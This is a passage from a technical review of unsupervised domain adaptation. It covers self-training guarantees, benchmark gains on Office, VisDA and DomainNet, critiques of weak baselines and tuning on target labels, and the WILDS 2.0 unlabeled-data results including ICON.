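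Later researchers looked for assumptions that fit real data better than the assumption that the domains are close together. For contrastive pretraining, Shen and colleagues assume that augmentations connect images of the same class across domains. The guarantees for self-training rely instead on assumptions about the starting classifier and the shape of the target data.

### Self-training with a good start and connected classes

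Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, analyze a method close to FixMatch. A source classifier labels the target data, and a new model learns to fit these pseudo-labels while giving the same prediction to neighboring inputs. Two inputs are neighbors if augmentation plus a small change can make them coincide. The guarantee has three conditions:

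- Good start: the source classifier mislabels less than a third of the target inputs in every class.
- Expansion: take any group of inputs in a class that is no larger than the largest mislabeled share. The group and its neighbors together must make up at least c times the group's share of the class, or the whole class, with c above 3.
- Separation: augmentations and small changes alter the true class for at most a small share μ of inputs.

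The new model's error is then at most

2/(c − 1) × starting error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

In this formula, c can't exceed 1 divided by the largest share of any class that the source classifier mislabels. Suppose the source classifier mislabels 20% of each class, c is 5, and μ is 1%. The new error is then at most 0.5 × 20% + 2.5 × 1% = 12.5%.

Self-training can correct errors in this way because mislabeled inputs have many correctly labeled neighbors. The model has to predict the same class for neighbors, and correcting the few wrong labels changes fewer labels than overruling the right ones. The distance between source and target has no direct effect, because the source affects the result only through the quality of the initial labels.

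If most labels in a region are wrong, enforcing consistency spreads the errors, as in the earlier example where the detector began by mislabeling three of five normal patches. If expansion fails, a rare type of tumor may have no connection to other tumors. If the source classifier then mislabels every patch of that type, none has a correctly labeled neighbor, and self-training keeps the error. If separation fails, for example because removing color makes some tumor patches look normal, the model may spread labels from one class to the other. Stronger augmentation creates more neighbors, which raises c, but it can also raise μ.

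These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Self-training succeeded in the earlier example even though the detector started by misclassifying one of the two tumor patches, well over a third of the class. Expansion is hard to check. Wei and colleagues expect it to hold for the full distribution of images but not for a finite training set, whose images lie too far apart, so they looked for evidence in images from a generative model. The starting error is easier to check with labeled target patches. With 100 patches from a class and a true error of 20%, the estimate has a standard error of 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish 20% from a third.

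### Gradual shift

Sometimes the source classifier is too inaccurate on the target for direct self-training, but unlabeled data exists from intermediate domains. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, propose self-training on each domain in turn. The current model labels data from the next domain, a new model learns from those labels, and the process repeats until it reaches the target. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) analyzes the same procedure.

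Kumar and colleagues' guarantee requires a good linear classifier for every domain, unchanged class proportions and small steps between successive domains. A step is small if every point in a class moves less than the margin, the distance the model is trained to keep between its boundary and the data. A model that classifies one domain correctly with this margin will then also classify the next one correctly.

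Errors can still build up over successive shifts. If each shift is a share s of the margin, the upper bound on the loss after T steps is the starting loss times (2/(1 − s))^(T+1), plus a term for finite samples. With s = 0.2 and a starting loss of 0.1%, the bound without that term is about 3.9% after three steps and 61% after six. Kumar and colleagues also construct cases where the loss does grow exponentially, so ruling out this growth requires further assumptions. For example, if each class follows a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, a good starting classifier and unlimited unlabeled data are enough to keep the classifier optimal throughout.

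They tested the idea on digits rotated by up to 60 degrees and on American high school portraits, where the task was to predict gender. The labeled portraits were from 1905 to 1935, and the target portraits were from 1969 to 1973.

| Training | Accuracy on rotated digits | Accuracy on portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on target images alone | 33.0% | 76.9% |
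| Self-training on all unlabeled images together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training stage by stage | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two rows use the same unlabeled images, so the gain between them comes from the order of the images. The type of intermediate data matters too. In another test, the share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees grew gradually, but the intermediate sets contained no partly rotated digits, and accuracy was only 33.5%. Regularization, which keeps the model from fitting its own labels too closely, was also necessary. In a separate comparison, removing it lowered accuracy on the rotated digits from 84% to 46%.

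### Spurious features

A source model may rely on a feature that predicts the label only in the source. For example, if most tumor slides in the training data come from one scanner, the model may learn to recognize the scanner. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that self-training can stop a model from relying on such a feature when the feature is unrelated to the label in the target. The proof covers linear models, with self-training that updates the pseudo-labels after every training step.

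A spurious feature adds noise to the model's score in the target. Let t be the score. Its sign gives the predicted class and its size gives the confidence. Let the self-training loss be e^(−|t|), which falls as confidence rises. If the genuine features contribute 3 to the score and the spurious one adds or subtracts 1 at random, the average loss is (e^(−2) + e^(−4))/2 ≈ 0.077, compared with e^(−3) ≈ 0.050 without the spurious feature, so training reduces its weight. But if the genuine features contribute 0, the loss is e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 with the spurious feature and 1 without it, so training increases its weight.

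Success depends on the balance between these two kinds of input. The theorem requires a source classifier that is already fairly accurate on the target and gives the spurious feature little weight. It also requires well-separated clusters, with the classifier's confidence spread smoothly from high to low across inputs. High accuracy alone is not enough, because if the classifier is extremely confident on nearly all inputs, those inputs barely change its weights, and a few inputs it is uncertain about can increase the weight of the spurious feature.

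Chen and colleagues tested self-training in 2020 on colored digits, where color matched the digit in most source images but was random in the target. When color matched in 95% of source images, self-training raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. At 97%, the source model relied more on color and started at 72%, and self-training lowered its accuracy to 67%. The training objective rewards greater confidence in both cases, so a developer could not tell from a rise in confidence whether accuracy had improved or worsened.

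## How large were the gains on Office, digits and VisDA, and how sound were the comparisons?

Researchers have tested adaptation methods mainly on a few image benchmarks, in which the source and target images show the same kinds of object in different styles. Every target image has a label, which researchers withhold during adaptation and use afterwards to measure accuracy.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images |
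|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | MNIST and USPS (handwritten), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) | 10 | Over 600,000 in SVHN alone |
| Office-31 | Amazon product pictures; office objects taken with a webcam and with a high-quality (DSLR) camera | 31 | 4,110 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photographs | 65 | About 15,500 |
| VisDA | Renderings of 3D models; objects cropped from photographs; objects cropped from video frames | 12 | About 280,000 |
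| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 345 | About 600,000 |

### What changes between the domains

The domains differ mostly in style and rendering, including color, texture, background and image quality. In Office-31, the webcam and DSLR pictures even show the same office. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) notes that SVHN is further from the handwritten digits because its images vary in shape and texture and often include parts of neighboring numbers. Office-Home's art and photographs came from sites such as Flickr, and its clip art came from clip-art sites, according to *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017).

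Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) made the source domain for *VisDA* by rendering 1,907 3D models from various angles and under different lighting, which gave 152,397 labeled images. They built one target domain from photographs in the COCO collection, for tuning methods, and another from YouTube videos, for testing them.

The meaning of the labels hardly changes between domains, since a bicycle is a bicycle in a rendering and in a photograph. Class proportions often change little too, sometimes by design. Peng and colleagues kept only 4,000 of the more than 120,000 pictures of people available in COCO, to even out the classes. Otherwise people would have made up about 70% of that target domain. With that imbalance, and with renderings spread evenly over the 12 classes, a model with perfectly aligned features and no source errors would have misclassified at least 62% of the target images,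 by the limit derived earlier. Balancing the classes therefore removed a difficulty that real data often has.

### The published gains

On VisDA, even the earliest results showed large gains. Peng and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, on the renderings and tested it on the COCO photographs. Accuracy, averaged over classes, was 28.1% for the source-only baseline, 45.5% for Deep CORAL, and 51.6% for DAN, another method that reduces the distance between source and target features. The fully labeled ceiling was 87.3%, so DAN closed about 40% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. DAN raised accuracy on bicycles from 3.7% to 47.4% but lowered it on cars from 52.2% to 31.9%.

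Larger networks gained about as much. *Generate To Adapt* (2017) reports a rise from 35.3% to 63.1% with ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and from 44.5% to 77.1% with ResNet-152, the 152-layer version.

The winner of the 2017 VisDA challenge reached 92.8% on the YouTube images, close to the 93.4% of a strong network trained with target labels. The winning team reported a source-only baseline of 45.3%, a gain of 47.5 points. The runner-up reached 87.7% from a baseline of 64.3%, a gain of 23.4 points. The winner's gain was about twice as large mostly because its baseline was 19 points lower; the final models were only 5.1 points apart.

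For Office-31, *Domain-Guided Conditional Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) lists an average accuracy of 80.4% for ERM, 86.3% for DANN, 88.3% for CDAN and 91.8% for the best method, all with ResNet-50. The average covers six source-target pairs, but the two between webcam and DSLR pictures leave almost no room for improvement because ERM already scores 96.6% in one direction and 99.2% in the other. On the other four pairs, the average rises from 71.6% with ERM to 88.0% with the best method.

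On digits, Long and colleagues reported an average of 93.1% for CDAN over three transfers in their 2017 paper. The size of the gain is clearer in the transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, which has the same handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that accuracy on this transfer was 57.7% with source-only training and 93.8% with DANN.

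Results for adaptation have been much less favorable on DomainNet. With photographs as the source and ResNet-101 as the network, the published source-only accuracy averages 33.0% over five targets. Two adaptation methods scored lower. ADDA, an adversarial method related to DANN, reached 25.7%, and MCD, which uses disagreement between two classifiers, reached 27.9%. *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected these figures from earlier work.

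The same method can also score differently from paper to paper. CDAN's average on Office-31 is 86.6% in *Towards Category and Domain Alignment* (2021), 87.9% in *Re-energizing Domain Discriminator with Sample Relabeling for Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2021) and 88.3% in the 2023 list. This spread of 1.7 points is more than half of the 3.2-point gain over CDAN that *Re-energizing Domain Discriminator* reports.

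### A stronger baseline on Office-Home

Results on Office-Home show how much of a published gain can come from a weak baseline. Kim and colleagues gathered published scores for a ResNet-50 with ordinary photographs as the source, and trained a new source-only model. The table also includes results from Musgrave and colleagues, who trained both the baseline and DANN themselves.

| Model (accuracy in %) | Art | Clip art | Product | Mean |
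|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, older published scores | 53.9 | 41.2 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| DANN, older published scores | 63.2 | 51.8 | 76.8 | 63.9 |
| Source-only, retrained in 2022 | 66.1 | 49.0 | 77.2 | 64.1 |
| Source-only, retrained in 2021 | 69.5 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 64.0 |
| DANN, retrained in 2021 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 79.9 | 68.5 |

DANN gains 12.3 points by the older scores, but the source-only model of Kim and colleagues matches DANN's published score without using any target images. They augmented the photographs with random crops, flips, color changes and conversion to gray, and chose the optimizer and learning rate by accuracy on a held-out fifth of the source data. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of augmentation from that of tuning. Software may also matter, since Kalluri and colleagues found that source-only scores differ between the code bases of published methods.

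The published DANN lacked the new training recipe, so the last two rows are a fairer comparison. With the same backbone and augmentation for both models, DANN gains 4.5 points, about a third of the published gain. Most of this comes from clip art, where accuracy rises by 10.5 points, compared with 0.5 for art and 2.4 for product pictures. The comparison still favors DANN, because Musgrave and colleagues used target labels to choose its settings.

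DomainNet did not have the same problem. When Kim and colleagues retrained the ResNet-101 baseline there, it averaged 32.9%, almost exactly the published 33.0%.

### How far apart are the methods when all are well tuned?

Musgrave and colleagues reimplemented methods from 20 papers, along with several simple baselines, and ran them on 19 source-target pairs: MNIST to MNIST-M, the six from Office-31 and the 12 from Office-Home. For each pair, every method started from the same source-only model. They tried 100 random settings per method and pair, picked the best using target labels, and averaged five training runs. They held out a fifth of each domain's images from training and measured accuracy only on the held-out target images.

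| Average accuracy (%) | Source-only | DANN | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 81.3 | 86.7 | 88.7 |
| Office-Home | 62.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

The best method on Office-Home was minimum class confusion (MCC), which trains the model to avoid splitting its predictions on target data between classes, and the best on Office-31 was MCC combined with DANN. Simple methods also did well. Minimum entropy, which only makes predictions on target data more confident, reached 66.7% on Office-Home, about level with CDAN's 66.0%.

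Adaptation did not always beat the source-only baseline, even when tuned with target labels. Of the 29 methods and combinations, two fell below the source-only average on Office-31 and seven did on Office-Home. The ranking of methods also depended on the dataset. On MNIST-M, MCC reached 63.1%, about 31 points behind DANN.

These differences are much smaller than those in the literature. Musgrave and colleagues reviewed 49 conference papers from 2015 to 2021, focusing on the source-target pair with the largest gap between the best method and the baseline. On that pair in Office-Home, the best method in the 2021 papers led the source-only model by an average of 32.5 points. The largest lead in Musgrave and colleagues' own experiments was 12.7 points. For Office-31, the figures were 26.5 and 16.4 points. The lead over DANN on Office-Home was 20.3 points in the papers and 7.9 in the experiments.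 Musgrave and colleagues note that papers seldom reimplement the baselines, so old scores for DANN and ERM can stay in results tables for years while training practice improves.

### What remains without target labels for tuning

Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tune it the Right Way* that adaptation methods are often very sensitive to their settings, yet a developer normally has no target labels to tune them with. They found that many papers either tuned on target labels or did not clearly explain how they tuned. Musgrave and colleagues checked the code of 35 papers and found that 33 used target labels to select models. Six of the papers described a label-free criterion, but the code for five of them used target labels instead.

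Criteria that use no target labels can only estimate target accuracy indirectly. One gives higher scores to models whose predictions on target data are individually confident but spread across all classes. Deep embedded validation (DEV) measures the loss on held-out source images, weighting images more heavily if they resemble the target data. Circular validation adapts the model to the target, uses its predicted labels to adapt back to the source, and checks how many of the original source labels it recovers. None of these criteria can rule out a model that is confidently wrong.

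When Musgrave and colleagues used such a criterion to choose both the method and its settings, much of the benefit disappeared. Models selected by the best criterion they tested averaged 77.8% on the six Office-31 pairs, compared with 89.8% for models selected using target labels. The 77.8% is below the source-only average of 81.3%, though that average comes from different target images.

The loss is smaller if the developer has already chosen a method. Tuning with DEV instead of target labels lowered DANN's accuracy on Office-31 by an average of 5.3 points, about as much as its whole lead over the source-only model. MCC lost 2.7 points of a 6.6-point lead. The benefit of adaptation therefore depends on how easy a method is to tune as well as on its accuracy at the best settings.

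In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 shallow methods, which adapt fixed features or a simple classifier instead of training a deep network. They used eight real datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals, and included label-free tuning throughout the comparison. In each run, they chose the settings on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another. They report that nine methods ranked above no adaptation on average when tuned without target labels, and 11 when tuned with them. The average ranks in their results table, however, put 13 above no adaptation.

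A better average rank can reflect a very small gain. On Office-Home, the best shallow method raised accuracy from 56% without adaptation to 58%, which closed about 8% of the gap to the 80% ceiling. Two methods raised accuracy from 59% to 97% on a dataset of newsgroup posts, but no method beat the 70% baseline on Amazon reviews.

Lalou and colleagues also tested seven deep methods on four of the datasets, again without target labels for choosing the settings:

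| Accuracy (%) | MNIST and USPS | Office-31 | Office-Home | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 85 | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Deep CORAL | 93 | 77 | 59 | 54 |
| DANN | 90 | 79 | 59 | 41 |
| MCC | 93 | 83 | 66 | 53 |
| Fully labeled ceiling | 98 | 96 | 83 | 56 |

All seven methods beat the source-only model on digits, five did on Office-31, four on Office-Home and none on brain signals. MCC's relative gain was about 62% on digits and 32% on each of the Office benchmarks. DANN's was 38% on digits but only 4% on Office-Home. Each deep-learning result comes from a single train-test split, so differences of a point or two mean little. The results may also be slightly optimistic, because Lalou and colleagues tuned each method with whichever criterion had produced its highest average target accuracy, and a developer could not know in advance which one that would be.

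### Scoring on the images used for adaptation

Kalluri and colleagues point out that most papers on Office-Home use the same target images for adaptation and testing. Even without labels, a method can fit the images it will be scored on, whereas the source-only model is not trained on them. This setup is reasonable if a developer only needs labels for one fixed collection, but the results are weaker evidence of accuracy on new images from the same domain.

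Scoring methods on the same target images they adapted to seems to raise accuracy only slightly on these benchmarks. Among methods that beat the source-only model, Musgrave and colleagues found average accuracies of 87.2% on the adaptation images and 85.7% on held-out images in Office-31, and 66.7% and 66.5% in Office-Home. Differences in baselines and tuning therefore matter more. Held-out accuracy is also imprecise on a dataset as small as Office-31, because a fifth of the DSLR pictures is only 100 images, and each one changes the accuracy by about one point.

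### The value of these benchmarks as controlled tests

The benchmarks still have advantages. Because every target image has a label, researchers can measure the accuracy reached by training on target labels and detect negative transfer. The source and target classes match, and the VisDA organizers also limited the differences in class size, so a failure is easier to trace to the change in style or to the method. On MNIST-M, where only the appearance of the digits changes, DANN gained 36 points over a baseline from the same experiment, so a weak published baseline can't explain the gain.

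Some of the shifts also occur in practice. Peng and colleagues chose renderings as their source because a graphics program can produce almost unlimited labeled images, while labeled photographs for robotics or medical imaging are expensive. A developer who trains on renderings for the same reason faces much the same task as in VisDA.

A familiar benchmark is also useful for checking an implementation. If a method fails on real data, the cause could be the data or a mistake in the code, and a test on a style shift can help show which. Sagawa and colleagues included DomainNet as this kind of control when they tested adaptation on the WILDS datasets.

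## What happened when the WILDS benchmark was given unlabeled data?

Most of the adaptation methods did no better than ERM when Sagawa and colleagues tested them in 2021 on WILDS 2.0, which adds 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. The benchmark tests the kinds of shift most developers face, such as a new hospital, camera or country, rather than one that is easy to build, such as a change from photographs to clip art. Sagawa and colleagues left out a code-completion dataset, where the data always comes with its labels, and a dataset of genetically altered cells, for which unlabeled images are not usually available. They did not change the labeled data or the metrics, so earlier results remain comparable, according to the WILDS website.

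### Eight datasets and their unlabeled data

| Dataset | Task | Shift | Unlabeled data in the experiments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal species (182 classes) | New cameras | 819,120 photographs from 3,215 extra cameras | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor or normal tissue | New hospital | 600,030 patches from the target hospital | Accuracy |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images (62 classes) | From 2002–2013 to 2016–2018 | 173,208 target images | Accuracy in the worst region |
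| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area from satellite images | New African countries | About 55,000 target images | Correlation with true wealth, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in field photographs | From Europe to North America and Australia | 8,997 target images | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Results of 128 laboratory tests on a molecule | New scaffolds (core structures) | 517,048 target molecules | Average precision |
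| CivilComments | Toxic or acceptable online comment | Comments that mention particular demographic groups | 1,551,515 extra comments | Accuracy in the worst group |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | New reviewers | 268,761 target reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

Macro F1 averages a score over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Each species' score combines the share of its photographs that the model identifies with how often the model is right when it names that species.

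The full collection also has unlabeled data from the source and validation domains of most datasets. For simplicity, Sagawa and colleagues used only one type per dataset. They used target data where it existed, and data from extra domains for iWildCam and CivilComments. The experiments therefore used about 4 million of the 14.5 million examples. None of the unlabeled examples appear in the test sets.

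### Tuning on other domains

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label, FixMatch, Noisy Student and two forms of self-supervised pretraining. For images they used SwAV, which trains the backbone to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster. For text they used masked language modeling, which trains the model to fill in hidden words.

For each method and dataset, the researchers tried ten random combinations of settings and kept the one that scored best on labeled data from the validation domains. In FMoW, for instance, the validation images date from 2013 to 2016, between the source and target periods. They then repeated the training with those settings three to ten times, depending on the dataset. The whole study took more than 600 runs and about 7,000 GPU hours.

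This is stricter than tuning on target labels, but it still assumes the developer has labels from at least one domain outside the source.

The comparison was otherwise close to even. All methods used the same labeled data and backbone, and on iWildCam, Camelyon17, FMoW and PovertyMap they all applied the same strong augmentation to the labeled images. Methods that used unlabeled data got roughly twice as much computation as ERM. The pretraining stage was an exception because it required too much computation to tune. SwAV pretraining alone took about three days on four processors for each dataset.

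### Results on the eight datasets

The table gives scores on the target, with the standard deviation across training runs in brackets. For PovertyMap, the deviation is across five ways of dividing the countries. Pretraining means SwAV for images and masked language modeling for text. A dash means no result, usually because the method does not suit the task.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining | Fully labeled |
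|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) | 31.9 (1.4) | 30.3 (0.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.1 (0.7) | 29.0 (2.0) | 44.0 (2.3) |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 (7.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 68.4 (9.2) | 67.7 (8.2) | 71.0 (4.9) | 86.7 (1.7) | 91.4 (2.0) | – |
| FMoW | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.1 (0.6) | 34.6 (1.7) | 33.7 (0.2) | 32.1 (2.0) | 37.8 (0.6) | 36.3 (1.0) | 58.7 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.10) | – | 0.30 (0.11) | 0.42 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.05) | – |
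| GlobalWheat | 50.5 (1.7) | – | – | 42.7 (4.8) | – | 49.3 (3.7) | – | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 (0.1) | 26.6 (0.2) | 20.4 (0.8) | 19.7 (0.1) | – | 27.5 (0.1) | – | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 (1.6) | – | – | 66.9 (2.6) | – | – | 65.7 (2.3) | 69.4 (0.6) |
| Amazon | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.3 (1.1) | – | – | 53.9 (0.7) | 56.4 (0.8) |

Adaptation methods scored above ERM in 5 of the 35 comparisons. In one, Pseudo-Label led by 0.3 points on CivilComments, far less than the variation between runs. In the other four, Noisy Student and SwAV each scored above ERM on both Camelyon17 and FMoW.

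Some of these four gains are more certain than others. A standard deviation describes the spread of single runs, and an average over several runs is more precise. If each Camelyon17 score averages ten runs, as is usual for this dataset, the leads of SwAV (9.4 points) and Noisy Student (4.7 points) each have a standard error of about 2.4 points. With three runs each on FMoW, Noisy Student's lead of 3.0 points has a standard error of about 0.9. SwAV's lead of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance.

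Both methods also made accuracy on Camelyon17 vary much less between training runs. This matters because a hospital normally trains one model and uses it. With ERM, a run one standard deviation below average would score about 75%, compared with 85% for Noisy Student and 89% for SwAV.

Several of the losses were large. DANN fell 13.6 points below ERM on Camelyon17. On the molecule dataset, DANN and Pseudo-Label each lost about 8 points from a baseline of only 28.3, with almost no variation between runs. Other differences were too small to count as failures. Noisy Student and DANN nearly matched ERM on iWildCam, and Noisy Student trailed it by 1.2 points on GlobalWheat, well within the spread between runs.

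A developer who looked only at source data would have missed the largest drops in accuracy. On held-out patches from the three training hospitals, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch both reached 91.3%, slightly more than ERM's 90.6%. At the target hospital, Pseudo-Label scored 14.3 points below ERM and FixMatch scored 11.0 points below.

### How much came from augmentation alone

The ERM column already includes strong augmentation. On Camelyon17, augmentation raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than SwAV then added with 600,000 unlabeled patches. Sagawa and colleagues point out that random color changes imitate the differences in staining between hospitals.

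On this dataset, CORAL with augmentation scored 77.9%, which is 7.1 points above ERM without augmentation but 4.1 points below ERM with it.

Augmentation helped less on other datasets. It raised ERM's score by 1.6 points on iWildCam and 1.1 on FMoW, and made no real difference on PovertyMap, where the images have infrared and other extra channels that the color changes do not alter.

### Comparison with the fully labeled ceilings

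In four datasets, Sagawa and colleagues had hidden the labels of the "unlabeled" examples. They revealed these labels and trained models with ERM on both these examples and the source examples, but not on the test examples.

On FMoW, the fully labeled model reached 58.7%, compared with 34.8% for ordinary ERM. Noisy Student closed 3.0 points of that 23.9-point gap, or about 13%, and SwAV closed about 6%. The gap partly reflects the amount of labeled data as well as its origin, since the fully labeled model had more than three times as many labels.

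On Amazon there was little to gain, because 268,761 additional labels from the target reviewers raised the score by 2.2 points, from 54.2% to 56.4%. Sagawa and colleagues also tried labels for 2.9 million reviews by other people, and reached only 54.7%. CivilComments had a similarly small gap of 2.8 points. ERM can do poorly on particular groups even with plenty of labeled data, so the weak results on the two text datasets provide little evidence of how well the methods use unlabeled text.

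iWildCam is different. Its ceiling of 44.0 is 11.8 points above ERM, and the additional labels came from the extra cameras, not the target ones. Photographs from other places therefore contain plenty that is useful for new cameras, but none of the six methods could extract it without the labels.

### Why did so many methods fail?

The first explanation Sagawa and colleagues offer is that SwAV, FixMatch and Noisy Student depend on data augmentation, which is best developed for ordinary photographs. Nobody had an equally reliable way to alter a molecule without changing its properties, so they ran Noisy Student without augmentation on the molecule data. They did the same on GlobalWheat. This removed much of what the method normally relies on.

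This does not explain the results on PovertyMap, where SwAV fell short of ERM even though it could use its image alterations and its training task does not depend on whether the final output is a class or a number. Sagawa and colleagues note that regression and satellite images with many channels have received little study.

They also suspect that FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels too early, before the model is accurate, whereas Noisy Student starts from a fully trained teacher. Noisy Student beat FixMatch on all four datasets where both ran, but other differences between the methods, such as FixMatch's confidence threshold, could also explain this.

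Batch normalization, which rescales features by their average and spread within the current batch, may also have affected the results. CORAL, DANN and Pseudo-Label normalized labeled and unlabeled images together, and FixMatch normalized labeled images together with the strongly altered copies of unlabeled ones. Noisy Student and SwAV kept the two kinds of data separate. On Camelyon17, the four methods that mixed them were the only ones that did worse than ERM. Tumor is much rarer in the unlabeled patches, which is already a problem for feature alignment, and mixing them with the labeled patches also changes the averages used for normalization. The experiments do not separate these possible causes.

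For iWildCam, Sagawa and colleagues point to the lack of target data. Every unlabeled photograph comes from a camera with no labels, which is a harder setting than FixMatch's original tests. The species also differ, since 108,452 of the 819,120 extra photographs have labels that never occur in the labeled training and test sets. The fully labeled experiment left these photographs out, but a self-training method has to assign a species from the training set to any of them it uses. About 13% of the possible pseudo-labels are therefore wrong, however good the model is.

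On the text datasets, masked language modeling may have added little because the model's original pretraining text already resembled online comments and reviews.

### The DomainNet control

To check their code, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on DomainNet, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. ERM classified 35.9% of the sketches correctly. The table shows how many points each method scored above or below ERM on DomainNet and three WILDS datasets.

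| Method | DomainNet | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| DANN | +3.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | +0.2 | −14.3 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| FixMatch | +14.3 | −11.0 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| Noisy Student | +3.8 | +4.7 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| SwAV | +2.3 | +9.4 | +1.5 | −3.2 |

Five of the six methods beat ERM on DomainNet's sketches, although Pseudo-Label's lead was smaller than the variation between runs. FixMatch was by far the best method on DomainNet but the worst on FMoW. Its success on sketches shows that refreshing pseudo-labels in every batch, or normalizing labeled and unlabeled images together, is not always harmful.

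The scores were broadly similar to earlier ones. DANN reached 39.4%, compared with 40.0% in previous work, and FixMatch reached 50.2%, compared with 45.3%. Pseudo-Label scored lower than before, at 36.1% compared with 40.6%, which Sagawa and colleagues attributed to tuning. Broken code is therefore unlikely to explain the losses on WILDS, at least for DANN and FixMatch. CORAL's poor results are harder to interpret because it failed the control and had no published score for this pair of domains to compare with.

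Sagawa and colleagues followed common practice on DomainNet and used target labels to choose the settings, which made the control easier than the main experiments in that respect. Some of the contrast between sketches and WILDS may come from this tuning instead of the type of shift. Tuning probably doesn't explain all of it, since FixMatch went from 14 points ahead of ERM to 11 points behind.

### What the experiments left untested

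The backbones were modest even for 2021. They included ResNet-50 for iWildCam, DenseNet-121 for Camelyon17 and FMoW, and DistilBERT, a compact language model, for text. ERM started from ImageNet weights on FMoW and iWildCam but from random weights on Camelyon17, which may be part of why pretraining on target images helped so much on Camelyon17.

Sagawa and colleagues used one type of unlabeled data per dataset and did not try other combinations. Camelyon17 also has 1.8 million unlabeled patches from the training hospitals, and GlobalWheat has 42,445 extra photographs, nearly five times as many as the target set. DANN and CORAL are early methods, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that newer alignment methods can do better. They also treated all source domains as one group, although the data includes the hospital or camera each image came from.

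Ten combinations of settings per method is also a small search for methods so sensitive to tuning. On Camelyon17, where the gains were largest, ERM's standard deviation was 7.4 points, so any comparison based on one or two runs is almost worthless.

### ICON and the leaderboard

The most complete later attempt came from Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023), in *Make the U in UDA Matter*, who ran one method on all eight datasets. They argue that existing methods carry the source classifier's reliance on spurious features over into the target. Their method, invariant consistency learning (ICON), first groups the target data into clusters without using the source classifier, and then trains a classifier that agrees with both the source labels and the target clusters:

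total loss = source loss + pair loss on target + α × self-training loss + β × variance of the source and target pair losses

The pair loss compares predictions for two inputs. Suppose the predicted probabilities of tumor and normal are (0.9, 0.1) for one patch and (0.8, 0.2) for another. The similarity of the predictions is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the patches belong to the same cluster, the loss is −ln 0.74 ≈ 0.30. If they belong to different clusters, it is −ln 0.26 ≈ 1.35, and training pushes the predictions apart. The loss requires deciding only whether two patches belong to the same cluster, not what each cluster represents. The variance term keeps the classifier from fitting one domain at the expense of the other.

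ICON works only if the target's clusters correspond to its classes. If slides group more strongly by scanner than by tissue, the classifier will learn from the clusters to recognize scanners. Yue and colleagues also assume that class is the only thing that separates the data the same way in both domains.

| Dataset | ERM, 2021 | Best adaptation method, 2021 | ICON, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 34.5 |
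| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 91.4 (SwAV) | 93.8 |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 39.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) | 0.49 |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) | 52.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | 28.3 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) | 68.8 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modeling) | 54.7 |

ICON beat the 2021 ERM result on six datasets and tied it on the other two, which put it at the top of the WILDS leaderboard for unlabeled data in late 2023. Its relative gain was about 21% on FMoW and 19% on iWildCam, so most of the gap to full labeling remained. Yue and colleagues suggest that it did less well on PovertyMap and the molecule dataset because neither had a pretrained backbone or a clear number of classes to use as the number of clusters.

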